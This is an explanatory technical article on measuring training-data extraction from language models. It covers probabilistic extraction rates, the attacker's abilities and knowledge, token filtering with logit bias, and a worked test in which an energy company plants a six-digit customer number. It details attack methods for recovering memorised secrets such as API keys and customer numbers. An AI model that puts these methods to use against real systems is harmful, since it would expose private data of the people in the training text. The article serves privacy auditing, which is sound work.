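# Token filtering and side information in training-data extraction from language models

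## How the chance of extracting training data is measured

A language model learns from a very large collection of text and can later output some of it word for word. Researchers say that a model has memorised training text when it stores that text, and they call recovering the text from the model's outputs training-data extraction. Extraction matters because training collections contain private details, such as phone numbers, and copyrighted works, such as novels. Whether an attempt succeeds is a matter of chance, because the same prompt may produce the training text once and something else the next time. Someone who can bar the model from outputting certain words (token filtering), or who already knows that the text sought is a nine-digit number (side information), may need far fewer attempts than an ordinary user. Calculating how many fewer requires first measuring the ordinary user's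 chance.

### Tokens and sampling schemes

Models process text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. They output one token at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities called the next-token distribution. A sampling scheme then picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. A query is one complete run of this process, from the prompt to the last token of the output.

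Greedy sampling always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. The other common schemes draw at random. Temperature sampling first divides every score by a number T, the temperature:

P(token) = exp(score / T) ÷ (sum of exp(score / T) over the whole vocabulary)

At T = 1, the model's distribution is unchanged. A lower T shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Nucleus sampling also zeroes and rescales, but it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least q, so the number of tokens kept varies.

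Suppose that a model with only five tokens to choose from has to continue "The meeting is on". The schemes would treat an invented distribution as follows (figures rounded):

| Next token | Unchanged (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, q = 0.75 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Friday | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
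| the | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shortening the list of candidate tokens can help or prevent the recovery of a particular text. If the training text has "Tuesday" here, top-2 sampling raises the chance of generating it from 0.25 to 0.38, but if the text has "Friday", recovery becomes impossible.

### From one query to many

The usual test is discoverable extraction. The tester splits a training example into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix, and counts the example as extractable if the output matches the suffix exactly. The prefix and suffix are commonly 50 tokens each. Most testers use greedy sampling, so one query is enough to classify an example as extractable or not.

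That test takes little compute, but few users are in the situation it describes. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often use random sampling and can send the same prompt many times. An attacker looking for a card number can often check candidates by other means, so one success in many attempts may be enough. The paper therefore defines an example as (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent queries with its prefix have a probability of at least p of returning the exact suffix at least once. With n = p = 1, this is the older test.

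The two numbers are tied together by a third, the extraction probability p_z, which is the chance that one query returns exactly the target suffix under a given sampling scheme. One query misses with probability 1 − p_z, and n independent queries all miss with probability (1 − p_z)^n. At least one therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_z)^n, and the definition asks that

1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p, or equivalently (1 − p_z)^n ≤ 1 − p.

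Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p_z), a negative number that reverses the inequality, gives the number of queries:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

When p_z is small, this comes to roughly 2.3 / p_z queries for a 90% chance and 3 / p_z for a 95% chance.

Computing p_z requires no sampling. The tester feeds the whole known text, prefix and suffix, through the model once, a procedure called teacher forcing. At every position, the model produces a next-token distribution based on the true preceding tokens. The tester applies the sampling scheme to each distribution (for top-40, keeping only the forty most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities), finds the probability of the token that actually comes next, and multiplies these probabilities over the suffix. In practice, the tester adds logarithms instead, because the product quickly becomes tiny. The same pass also gives p_z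 for any other split of the text into prefix and suffix. To check the calculation, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences for each of 250 Wikipedia examples, and the observed success rates matched the formula.

The method requires the suffix and the model's token probabilities, so only an evaluator who has the training text can use it. An attacker without that text has to send queries to the model.

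Because p_z is a product of token probabilities, it can be small even when each token is likely. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, p_z is only about 0.5%. For a 50-token suffix to reach a p_z of 0.1%, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 87%.

Later work has adopted the measure. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy auditing, includes it, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that recover a text's tokens over a series of sampling steps. For these models, p_z is the product of each token's probability at the step where it is recovered.

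### A suffix that greedy sampling misses

A single greedy query can miss a training text because of one token, as an example from Hayes and colleagues shows. They gave the first half of a 100-token training text to Pythia 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family trained by the research group EleutherAI. For the first 36 tokens of the second half, or suffix, the true token was also the model's most probable one. At the 37th, the true token ranked second, so greedy sampling chose a different token and the rest of its output diverged from the target. The older test therefore counts the text as not extractable, even though every remaining token of the true suffix ranked first when the model was given the true text before it.

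Top-40 sampling can choose the second-ranked token, and it returns the whole suffix with probability 16.2%. The expected number of queries needed for one success is 1 / 0.162, or about 6. But an attacker who stops at six queries fails about a third of the time. A 90% chance of success requires log(0.1) / log(0.838) ≈ 13.03 queries, which rounds up to 14, and a 99% chance requires 27.

In another example, from a Wikipedia article on a handball player, greedy sampling gave the year of his Olympics as 1984 instead of 1988. Top-40 sampling produced the correct suffix 9.09% of the time. The error was in a date, the kind of detail that an attacker would want and that is hard to predict from the surrounding words.

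### The Enron measurements

Hayes and colleagues then measured extraction across whole sets of examples. Their main test used 10,000 examples from the Enron dataset, a set of company emails within the Pile, which EleutherAI used to train Pythia. Each example had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. Greedy sampling recovered 1.3% of the suffixes from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. Top-40 sampling at temperature 1, repeated until the rate stopped rising, recovered 9.04% and 16.07%. A parallel test on the smaller model recovered unseen emails far less often, so chance explains little of these results.

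With unlimited queries, any suffix whose p_z is above zero will eventually turn up, so the maximum rate is the share of suffixes that the sampling scheme can produce. For Pythia 2.8B, about 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes had a probability of exactly zero under top-40 sampling, because each contained at least one token outside the forty most probable. The choice of k therefore caps the rate at 9.04%. Plain random sampling has no such cap because it leaves every token some probability, though most of the extra suffixes would take an impractical number of queries to extract.

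Greedy sampling can also overstate the risk. For Pythia 2.8B, the (n, p) extraction rate comes near the greedy rate of 1.3% only after more than 17 queries per example for an even chance of extraction (p = 0.5), and more than 169 for near-certainty (p = 0.999). A service that limits each user to a few attempts may therefore leak less than its greedy rate suggests.

Increasing k can also raise or lower the extraction rate, depending on the number of queries. With one query and p = 0.1, Hayes and colleagues found a rate of about 1.5% for k = 2, higher than for k = 40 or k = 80. As the number of queries grew, the rates for the larger values of k overtook it. A smaller k raises the probability of the suffixes that can still be generated, but it rules out more suffixes.

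Ranking models by greedy extraction alone can also misidentify which is riskier. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection, but GPT-Neo had the higher (n, p) rate whenever the two were compared at the same n and p.

### Newer models

EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023, and GPT-Neo is older, so the Enron rates are weak evidence of how much a current model leaks. Newer figures vary with the method. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives a range of 0.1% to 10% for earlier estimates of the memorised share of training sequences. Each estimate is an average for one procedure on particular models and data.

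*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the Enron test. It measured extraction from OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the model's public training data, again with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. Greedy sampling recovered 0.61%. Counting every suffix with a p_z of at least 0.1% under top-40 sampling raised the figure to 1.42%, and accepting up to five token edits raised it to 2.57%. The last two figures are lower bounds, because the search method can miss cases. So greedy sampling misses more than half of what repeated queries could recover. The gap is smaller than the sevenfold one for Pythia 2.8B, but the Enron maximum counted suffixes of any non-zero probability, while this test set a threshold of 0.1%, at which a 90% chance of extraction takes about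 2,300 queries. The 0.61% figure doesn't show that newer models memorise less, because the Pythia models also had lower rates on Wikipedia than on Enron.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B and two 7-billion-parameter models the first 50 tokens of training documents and sampled ten outputs per prompt, using nucleus sampling with q = 0.95 at temperature 0.7. Between 1.0% and 2.2% of the outputs contained the true 50-token continuation, mostly for documents with duplicates in the training data. This figure estimates the average of p_z over the examples. The same average can result from a few suffixes that the models produce nearly every time or from many that they produce occasionally.

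An average extraction rate is an especially poor guide to whether a model can reproduce a particular book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found that about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3, a collection of pirated books, were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. They then moved a 100-token window through individual books. In *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 90.89% of the text lay within some suffix with a p_z of at least 1%, and 43.26% within one with a p_z of at least 50%. For the novel *Sandman Slim*, the share at the 1% threshold was 0.38%.

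Models also memorise some text that they are too unlikely to produce for anyone to extract it in practice. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used a comparison with unseen text and found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book could be extracted with 100,000 queries per passage and a required success probability of 95%. In an extreme case, where p_z = 10⁻²¹, they calculate that a 95% chance of extraction takes about 3 × 10²¹ queries, which at a thousand per second would last almost seven times the age of the universe. They propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that a realistic number of queries will produce. This seems right for measuring risk, provided that the evaluator states the number.

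Developers' own reports show lower memorisation rates in newer models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's newer models memorised long text at a much lower rate than their predecessors, in a test on more than 700,000 training documents with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) has a similar finding for Google's open models. *VaultGemma* (2025), using about a million samples, reports that rates fell from one Gemma generation to the next. It also found no detectable memorisation in a version trained with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the resulting model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no rate and states only that the developers filtered the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation".

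It is less clear how reassuring this trend is, because the Gemini 2.5 test follows the method of an earlier Gemini report, which Hayes and colleagues cite as an example of measurement by greedy sampling. A falling greedy rate means that a single greedy query is less likely to extract training data. The Pythia and GPT-Neo results show that the rate need not also fall for someone who queries the model a thousand times.

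All these tests also assume a fairly weak attacker. Hayes and colleagues list this as a limitation. They study "a relatively benign adversary" who can reach the model only through its API and has "limited side information", and they leave stronger attackers to other work. Their rates do not cover an attacker who can set the probability of chosen tokens to zero, or one who knows before the first query that the suffix contains only digits.

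## Stating what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows

To measure the risk from a stronger attacker, an evaluator first has to describe the attacker's abilities and knowledge. Abilities are what the attacker can do with the model, such as sending a thousand prompts or changing the temperature. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned elsewhere about the target, such as its length.

### Abilities and knowledge

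The most basic attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) describes extraction as a game in which roughly this kind of attacker receives a prefix and wins by predicting the suffix. The attacker may query the model but not inspect its weights or internal states. Other attackers can also see token probabilities, set the temperature or the k in top-k sampling, ban tokens, or force the output into a format. An attacker who has the model's weights can do all of these.

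Researchers differ on how much of this to assume. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, let the attacker see outputs and their probabilities but not change any generation settings, which they consider typical of commercial models. Their attacker can also reword prompts and query several versions of a model. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, assume the attacker can set the temperature and k and see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. An extraction rate measured under either set of assumptions excludes attacks that the other allows.

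An attacker's abilities also include how many queries they can make, and commercial limits can be high. More and colleagues report that in September 2024 OpenAI's cheapest paid tier allowed 500 GPT-4 queries a minute. That is 720,000 a day, enough for a 90% chance of extracting any given suffix with a p_z above about 3 in a million. Hayes and colleagues suggest basing n on the attacker's computing budget. They recommend no standard values for n and p, because a leaked phone number matters more than a leaked stock phrase.

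Most tests assume the attacker knows a 50-token prefix from the training text, which is already a good deal of knowledge. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) reduces the prefix to 2, 4 or 8 tokens, to represent an attacker who knows a patient's name and wants the rest of the record. An attacker may also know the target's length, its alphabet (the characters it can contain), its format (which characters can appear in each position), or a list of candidates that includes it.

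A way to verify guesses also counts as knowledge, because it provides information about the secret from outside the model. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, extracted API keys and similar credentials, which programs use to connect to online services. To find out which keys were real, they tried to connect to the service with the key or searched for it on GitHub. An attacker who has a thousand different outputs and no way to check them has to choose one without knowing whether it is correct.

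Token filtering is useful only to an attacker who can ban tokens and knows which ones to ban. An attacker who knows that a customer number contains only digits, but has only a chat window, can discard answers with letters in them but can't stop the model from producing them. Access to the weights lets an attacker ban any token, but an attacker with no idea what the secret looks like has no reason to choose one over another.

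### Grades of filter

A token filter sets the probability of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. The tokens it leaves available at a given position are the allowed set. Top-k sampling does the same, but it selects tokens by their probability, whereas an attacker with a filter selects them by their content. The increase in extraction probability from a filter depends on the model, but filters can also be graded by the knowledge an attacker needs to use them.

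A single fixed list of banned tokens requires the least of an attacker. The list might contain only the marker that ends the model's output. Nie and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a code model from Meta, often produced this marker early and left a key unfinished. An attacker who knows roughly how long the key is can prevent this by banning the marker.

An attacker using a fixed alphabet lists the tokens that may appear and bans all others. Nie and colleagues did this with open-weight models. For test keys from the payment company Stripe, which have 24 characters after a fixed prefix, they allowed only tokens made of letters and digits. They used a single alphabet even when they knew more about the format. A Google OAuth client ID, which identifies an application to Google, starts with twelve digits, but their filter for these IDs allowed lower-case letters from the first position.

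An attacker can use that extra knowledge by applying a rule at each position. Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, built a tool that restricts a model's output to text matching a regular expression, a compact notation for a text pattern. The tool turns the pattern into a graph whose paths are the permitted strings. It then has to convert the graph from characters to tokens, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. GPT-2 can produce the word "The" in four ways, from a single token to one token per letter. *Replicating ReLM Results* (2025) describes the memorisation test, which used the fixed opening "https://" followed by a pattern for valid web addresses.

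A token-filtering rule for a six-digit number may have to track how many digits have been generated. If the model's tokens hold one to three digits each, for example, the rule must ban three-digit tokens once four digits are in place. If the attacker has a list of candidates, a narrower rule can allow only tokens that continue at least one of them.

The last grade is a filter chosen with the answer in view. Suppose that the secret is 482915 and the evaluator allows only the correct next token at each position. Rescaling divides that token's probability by the total probability of the allowed set, which is the same number:

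P(correct token) / P(correct token) = 1

The product over all positions is p_z = 1. This holds for any model that gives the correct tokens nonzero probability, including a model with random weights or one trained before the number existed. The test therefore measures nothing, because the evaluator has supplied the secret through the filter.

A milder version of this error is harder to notice. Suppose the filter leaves two digits at each of the six positions, the correct one and a random decoy. A model that has learned nothing about the number and picks evenly between the two digits will return it with probability 1/2⁶, or 1 in 64. An evaluator who compares this with the 1 in 1,000,000 chance of guessing six random digits would report a leak at more than 15,000 times the chance rate.

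Liu and colleagues also use the answer, but to find a ceiling on what any choice of temperature and k could achieve. At each position they set k to the rank r of the correct token and raise the temperature until the r remaining tokens are almost equally likely, which gives the correct token a probability of about 1/r. They acknowledge that a realistic attacker couldn't do this, because the attacker doesn't know the correct token's rank. Using the answer is legitimate for finding a ceiling, but the result is not the success rate of an attack.

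### The secret-oblivious condition

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, state a condition that separates strong attackers from meaningless ones. In their version of the extraction game, a training document consists of a public prefix c and a secret suffix z. The attacker may send any number of prompts, adapt them to earlier results, read the next-token probabilities and decode in any way. The attacker then submits at most m guesses. The condition is that the attack must be secret-oblivious, meaning that the attacker chooses the prompts, decoding method and guesses using only c and the released model.

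The condition places no limit on side information, which is anything the attacker knows about the target apart from the model's answers. The attacker may know the secret's format or even have read the rest of the training data. But the evaluator must include this knowledge in the baseline, which is the best chance of guessing the secret from side information alone. For an attacker with m guesses, Che and colleagues calculate the baseline as the combined probability of the m most likely secrets, given everything the attacker knows. For one guess at a random six-digit number, the baseline is 1 in 1,000,000. If the attacker knows that the number begins with 48, the baseline rises to 1 in 10,000, so a success rate at that level is no longer evidence of memorisation.

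The condition is needed for a comparison with the same attack on a model trained without the document. That model can reveal nothing about z beyond the side information already counted, so a secret-oblivious attacker builds the list independently of z, and the chance that it contains z cannot exceed the baseline. A success rate reliably above the baseline must then come from training on the document. This reasoning fails if the filter depends on z, because the attack could then succeed every time even on a model trained without the document. Che and colleagues' privacy bounds rely on the same step.

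Evaluators usually know the secret, because they planted it or hold the training data. Che and colleagues allow them to run the attack as long as they use the secret only to score the outcome. Teacher forcing meets this condition if the attacker could have applied the same filter at each position. The filter may depend on the digits generated so far, which the attacker can see, but not on the next correct digit.

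The secret can also influence an attack in less obvious ways. Two keys with the same number of characters may have different numbers of tokens, so a tester who stops the output at the target's exact token count is using information taken from the secret itself. Nie and colleagues avoided this by stopping at the character length that the format requires. They also chose the weight in their decoding method that recovered the most real secrets. This kind of tuning is valid only if the secrets used for it are excluded from scoring.

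A simple way to check whether an attack is secret-oblivious is to replace the secret with another value that fits the same side information and set up the attack again. If any prompt, filter, setting or stopping rule changes, the attack fails the check.

### What current interfaces allow

Anyone who has a model's weights can filter its output, because the person running the model can change the probabilities before each token is drawn. Hosted services differ. Liu and colleagues compared several in April 2026:

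| Service | Token probabilities returned | User control of sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | No |
| Anthropic Claude | None | Yes |
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | Top 5 | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Top 20 | Yes |
| Google Gemini | Top 20 | Yes |

More and colleagues assume that the attacker sees probabilities but cannot change the sampling, a combination that none of these services has. Changing the sampling here means adjusting settings such as the temperature and the cut-off for top-k or nucleus sampling. It doesn't necessarily include banning tokens, for which OpenAI has a separate setting called logit_bias.

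With this setting, the user gives chosen tokens a bias between −100 and 100, which the service adds to their scores before it computes probabilities. According to OpenAI's API reference, a value of −100 should ban a token and 100 should force its selection. OpenAI's help article *using logit bias to define token probability* states only that −100 blocks the token "in most cases". Banning a word can take more than one entry. In the article's example, to stop a model from continuing "Once upon a" with "time", the user has to ban two tokens, one with a leading space and one without.

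The same setting can restrict the output to a fixed alphabet, such as the digits. If the user gives every digit token a bias of 100, the weight of each one is multiplied by e¹⁰⁰. The digits keep their relative probabilities, and the probabilities of all other tokens fall to almost zero. But one list of biases applies to the whole answer, so using a different rule at each position would require a separate request for every token.

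Structured output, a feature that makes a model's answer follow a format the user supplies, might provide such a rule directly. It works as a token filter only if the service bans tokens during generation. If the service instead checks finished answers and retries the ones that don't fit, the token probabilities stay the same.

Access also varies between models from the same company. Another OpenAI help article advises choosing a model that supports logit_bias, so some evidently don't. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do not support returning probabilities, but the same user obtained some from GPT-5.1. According to *gpt 6 astra*, a page by LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to models, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting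 while its reasoning is switched on. These two sources are weaker evidence than official documentation, but they fit the table, where GPT-5 offers less control than GPT-4.

An evaluator should therefore test the exact model and record the date. The evaluator can, for example, ban a token that the model almost always produces after a certain prompt and check whether it still appears. A developer who plans to release the weights should include filtering in the evaluation even if its hosted service doesn't allow it.

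### A specification for a six-digit customer number

Suppose that an energy company has trained a customer-service model on its own emails, and wants to know whether an outsider could recover a customer's number. It planted an artificial email in the training data, and describes the attacker as follows:

| Part | Item | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Secret | The number in the planted email, drawn at random from 000000 to 999999 |
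| Abilities | Access | Hosted service that returns text only |
| | Sampling | Temperature 1, no top-k or nucleus cut-off |
| | Filtering | One list of token biases per request |
| | Queries | 1,000 |
| Knowledge | Prefix | The email up to "Your customer number is #" |
| | Length and alphabet | Six characters, all digits |
| | Further format | None, such as a check digit |
| | Candidate list | None |
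| | Verification | A login page that allows three attempts |
| Test | Filter used | The ten digit tokens at every position, with output limited to six tokens |
| | Success | The secret is among the three numbers submitted |
| | Baseline | 3 in 1,000,000 |

In this invented model, every digit is a separate token, so the attacker can restrict the output to six-digit numbers with just a fixed alphabet and a limit on output length. If tokens could hold up to three digits, the same settings could produce up to eighteen digits, and the attacker would need a rule for each position.

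The limit of three login attempts makes a large difference to the result. Under (n, p)-discoverable extraction, the secret counts as extracted if it appears anywhere in the 1,000 outputs, which would happen about 0.1% of the time if the model chose digits at random. But this attacker can try only three numbers, and might submit the three that came up most often. The company could report both figures, as long as it compares each with its own baseline.

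If outsiders could learn that all recent customer numbers begin with 48, the company would add those digits to the prompt and limit the output to four tokens. The baseline for three attempts would rise to 3 in 10,000.

To keep the attack secret-oblivious, one employee draws the number and plants the email. A colleague who never sees the number writes the prompt, the filter and the rule for choosing the three guesses. The first employee then checks whether the number is among the guesses.

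## Computing the extraction probability after tokens are removed

The attacker in the energy company's specification can restrict every answer to digits. To measure how much this helps, the company can extend the teacher-forced pass that gives the extraction probability p_z. At each position, the company records the probability of the correct token, as before, and also the allowed mass, which is the total probability the unfiltered model gives to the tokens the filter allows.

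### The renormalisation formula

Let M_t be the allowed mass at position t of the secret. Rescaling divides the probability of each remaining token by M_t. If the correct token is among them, its probability rises from P(correct token) to P(correct token) / M_t. For a secret of L tokens, multiplying over all the positions gives

filtered p_z = p_z ÷ (M_1 × M_2 × … × M_L)

If the filter bans even one of the correct tokens, the filtered p_z is zero, and no number of queries will produce the secret.

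Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the same formula for constrained decoding, which bans tokens during generation to force a model's output into a required format. Developers use it to get valid program code or JSON, a common data format. The paper is concerned with making software work rather than with privacy.

A filter's gain is the factor by which it raises p_z, which equals 1 divided by the product of the allowed masses. No allowed mass exceeds 1, so a filter that permits the secret never lowers the chance per query. The gain cannot exceed 1 / p_z, because the filtered probability cannot exceed 1. For example, a model that gives each of six correct tokens a probability of 0.9 already returns the secret 53% of the time, so no filter could double that rate. Filters help most with secrets that the model has only partly learned.

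Small gains at each token compound over a long suffix. Suppose each token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.9, and a filter removes half of the probability on the other tokens at each position, so every M_t is 0.95. The filter then raises p_z about thirteenfold, from about 0.5% to about 6.7%.

The allowed mass M_t at each position depends on the tokens before it, so the company has to compute it using the preceding tokens of the true secret. It also needs the probabilities of all the allowed tokens. If a service returns only the 20 most likely tokens, the company can only compute a range for M_t. For example, if the digits among those 20 have a total probability of 0.58, and all 20 together have 0.97, the unseen tokens share 0.03 and M_t lies between 0.58 and 0.61.

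### A six-digit number

Suppose that at every position of the secret number, the company's model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.3 and all ten digits together a probability of 0.6. The other 0.4 goes to words, spaces and punctuation. A digits-only filter changes the figures as follows:

| | Unfiltered | Digits only |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correct digit | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 |
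| p_z | 0.3⁶ = 0.000729 | 0.5⁶ = 0.015625 |
| Expected queries for one success | 1,372 | 64 |
| Queries for an even chance of success | 951 | 45 |

The gain is 1 / 0.6⁶, or 21.4. The last row comes from the query formula, log(0.5) / log(1 − p_z), rounded up.

A high gain is not evidence that the model has memorised the number. A model that has learned nothing about the number might spread the same 0.6 evenly over the ten digits, at 0.06 each. Filtering would raise its p_z from about 0.00000005 to 0.000001, also a factor of 21.4, but 0.000001 is just the baseline for guessing six random digits. The company should compare the filtered p_z with that baseline and use the gain only to measure what the filter adds.

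A poor prompt can also cause a high gain. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model that has to solve a simple equation and answer in JSON. The model would normally begin with ordinary words, so the allowed mass is close to zero for the first few tokens. When forced to use the format, the model answers 27 instead of the correct 14. When it first writes an unconstrained draft and then puts the answer into JSON with the draft in context, the allowed mass is higher and the answer is correct.

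The same thing can happen in an extraction test. Suppose an attacker asks a question that the model would normally answer with a sentence, but the filter forces the reply to start with a digit. The correct first digit might have a probability of 0.002 and all digits together 0.01, so the filter multiplies the correct digit's probability by 100, to 0.2. If the attacker uses the original email as the prompt instead, the figures in the table apply. The filter then multiplies the probability by only 1.67, but this attack is more likely to produce the correct digit because the resulting probability is 0.5.

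### Filtering compared with discarding invalid outputs

An attacker who can't ban tokens can still send ordinary queries and discard every output that isn't a six-digit number. Suppose the digits have a total probability of 0.6 at each position, whatever digits came before. An output is then valid with probability 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. On average, the attacker needs 1,372 queries to get the secret once, and 64 of the outputs are valid numbers. With the filter, the attacker needs 64 queries on average, because every output is a valid number.

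In this case the filter saves about 1,300 queries but no guesses. With or without it, the attacker has about 64 numbers to try, or slightly fewer after removing repeats. If the attacker can easily make more queries but the login page locks after a few attempts, the filter seems of little use.

But an attacker with a fixed number of queries can use the extra valid outputs to choose better guesses. The company's specification allows 1,000 queries and three login attempts. Suppose the nine wrong digits at each position share the remaining 0.3 probability equally. On average, the secret appears about 16 times among 1,000 filtered outputs, and each number with one wrong digit appears fewer than two times. The secret will almost certainly be among the three most frequent outputs. Without the filter, only about 47 outputs are valid and the secret appears 0.7 times on average, so the attacker often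 cannot distinguish it from the other valid outputs.

Some attackers can imitate a filter by discarding single tokens instead of whole outputs. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) describe the basic procedure in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, which is to draw a token, check whether the format allows it, and draw again if not. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under a filter, and the expected number of draws is 1 / M_t. The attacker needs a service that will continue a partly written answer one token at a time. Each digit of the customer number would take 1.67 draws on average, and each complete number would take ten. The first success would come after about 640 one-token requests, compared with 1,372 six-token queries for an attacker who discards whole outputs. Disabling token bans therefore slows filtering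 but does not prevent it if users can still continue partial answers.

Discarding whole outputs is much less practical when formats are stricter. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of unfiltered outputs are valid in many structured domains.

### Why filtering differs from conditioning on a valid output

In the six-digit case, a valid output is the secret with probability 1 in 64 whether the attacker filters tokens or discards invalid outputs. In general, the two methods give different probabilities. Discarding invalid outputs conditions on validity, which divides the probability of every valid string by the same number, the total probability of all valid strings (Z below). Filtering divides each string's probability by the product of the allowed masses along that string, and this product can vary between strings.

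For example, a model might have to produce a two-symbol code of 0s and 1s. The first symbol is 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each. After a 0, the second symbol is also 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each. After a 1, the model writes another 1 with probability 0.1 and something invalid, such as a hyphen, with probability 0.9. The valid strings are 00, 01 and 11, and their total probability is Z = 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.55.

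| String | Unfiltered | Filtered | Conditioned on a valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.25 | 0.25 / (1 × 1) = 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.55 = 0.455 |
| 01 | 0.25 | 0.25 / (1 × 1) = 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.55 = 0.455 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.05 / (1 × 0.1) = 0.5 | 0.05 / 0.55 = 0.091 |

Both 0 and 1 are allowed at the first position, so the filter leaves their equal probabilities unchanged. After a 1, the filter allows only another 1, so every output that starts with 1 becomes 11. Discarding disallowed outputs instead would have removed nine out of ten of the outputs that start with 1.

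The filter also reverses the ranking. The unfiltered model is five times as likely to write 00 as 11, but the filtered model is twice as likely to write 11 as 00. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general rule that filtering multiplies the ratio of two valid strings' probabilities by the inverse ratio of their allowed-mass products. Here the ratio of 11 to 00 is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 before filtering, and filtering multiplies it by 1 / 0.1 = 10, giving 2. An attacker who submits the most frequent filtered output would therefore try 11 first, although 00 and 01 are both more probable without the filter.

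The effect on the number of guesses therefore depends on the secret:

| Secret | Discarding: expected queries | Discarding: valid guesses | Filtering: expected queries, all valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six-digit number | 1,372 | 64 | 64 |
| 00 | 4 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 11 | 20 | 11 | 2 |

If the secret is 00, the filter saves no queries and nearly doubles the number of guesses, but if the secret is 11, it reduces both queries and guesses. In general, filtering takes fewer guesses than discarding when the product of the allowed masses along the secret is smaller than Z, and more when it is larger.

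*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that, after a given prefix, filtering and conditioning give the same next-token distribution if and only if every allowed token leaves the model with the same chance of completing a valid output. In the six-digit case, any first digit leaves a chance of 0.6⁵, so the two methods agree on the first digit. In the two-symbol case, they differ on the first symbol because a 0 leaves a chance of 1 and a 1 leaves a chance of 0.1. The paper also shows that the possible difference at one step grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest of these chances.

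Formats with outputs of different lengths can produce the same problem. In one counterexample, the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "b" 40% of the time but rarely follows it with "a". With filtering, the model still starts with "b" 40% of the time, but only 6.25% of the valid outputs it produces without filtering start with "b".

A format can also cause filtering to concentrate probability on a single string. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, consider a model that chooses five binary digits at random, with a format that allows 00000 or any string starting with 1. There are 17 valid strings, so conditioning gives each a probability of 1/17. Filtering gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because after a first 0 the filter allows only more 0s. Each of the other 16 strings stays at 1/32. A tester who planted 00000 as the secret would measure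 a 16-fold gain from the filter, while one who planted 10110 would measure no gain, so a single planted secret is a poor basis for judging a filter when the format is this lopsided.

### Correcting the difference

A sampler can turn filtering into conditioning by multiplying each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model will complete a valid output after it, and then rescaling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance "expected future grammaticality", a term from earlier work. In the two-symbol example, the two possible first symbols get weights of 0.5 × 1 and 0.5 × 0.1, which rescale to 0.909 and 0.091.

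Those chances are hard to compute because they involve every possible continuation. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that computing the total probability of all valid outputs is #P-hard, even when the only requirement is a fixed length and an end marker. Researchers know of no efficient general method for #P-hard problems. But the result concerns the worst case over a broad class of models, and a six-digit format has only a million strings, so an evaluator with enough time could add up their probabilities.

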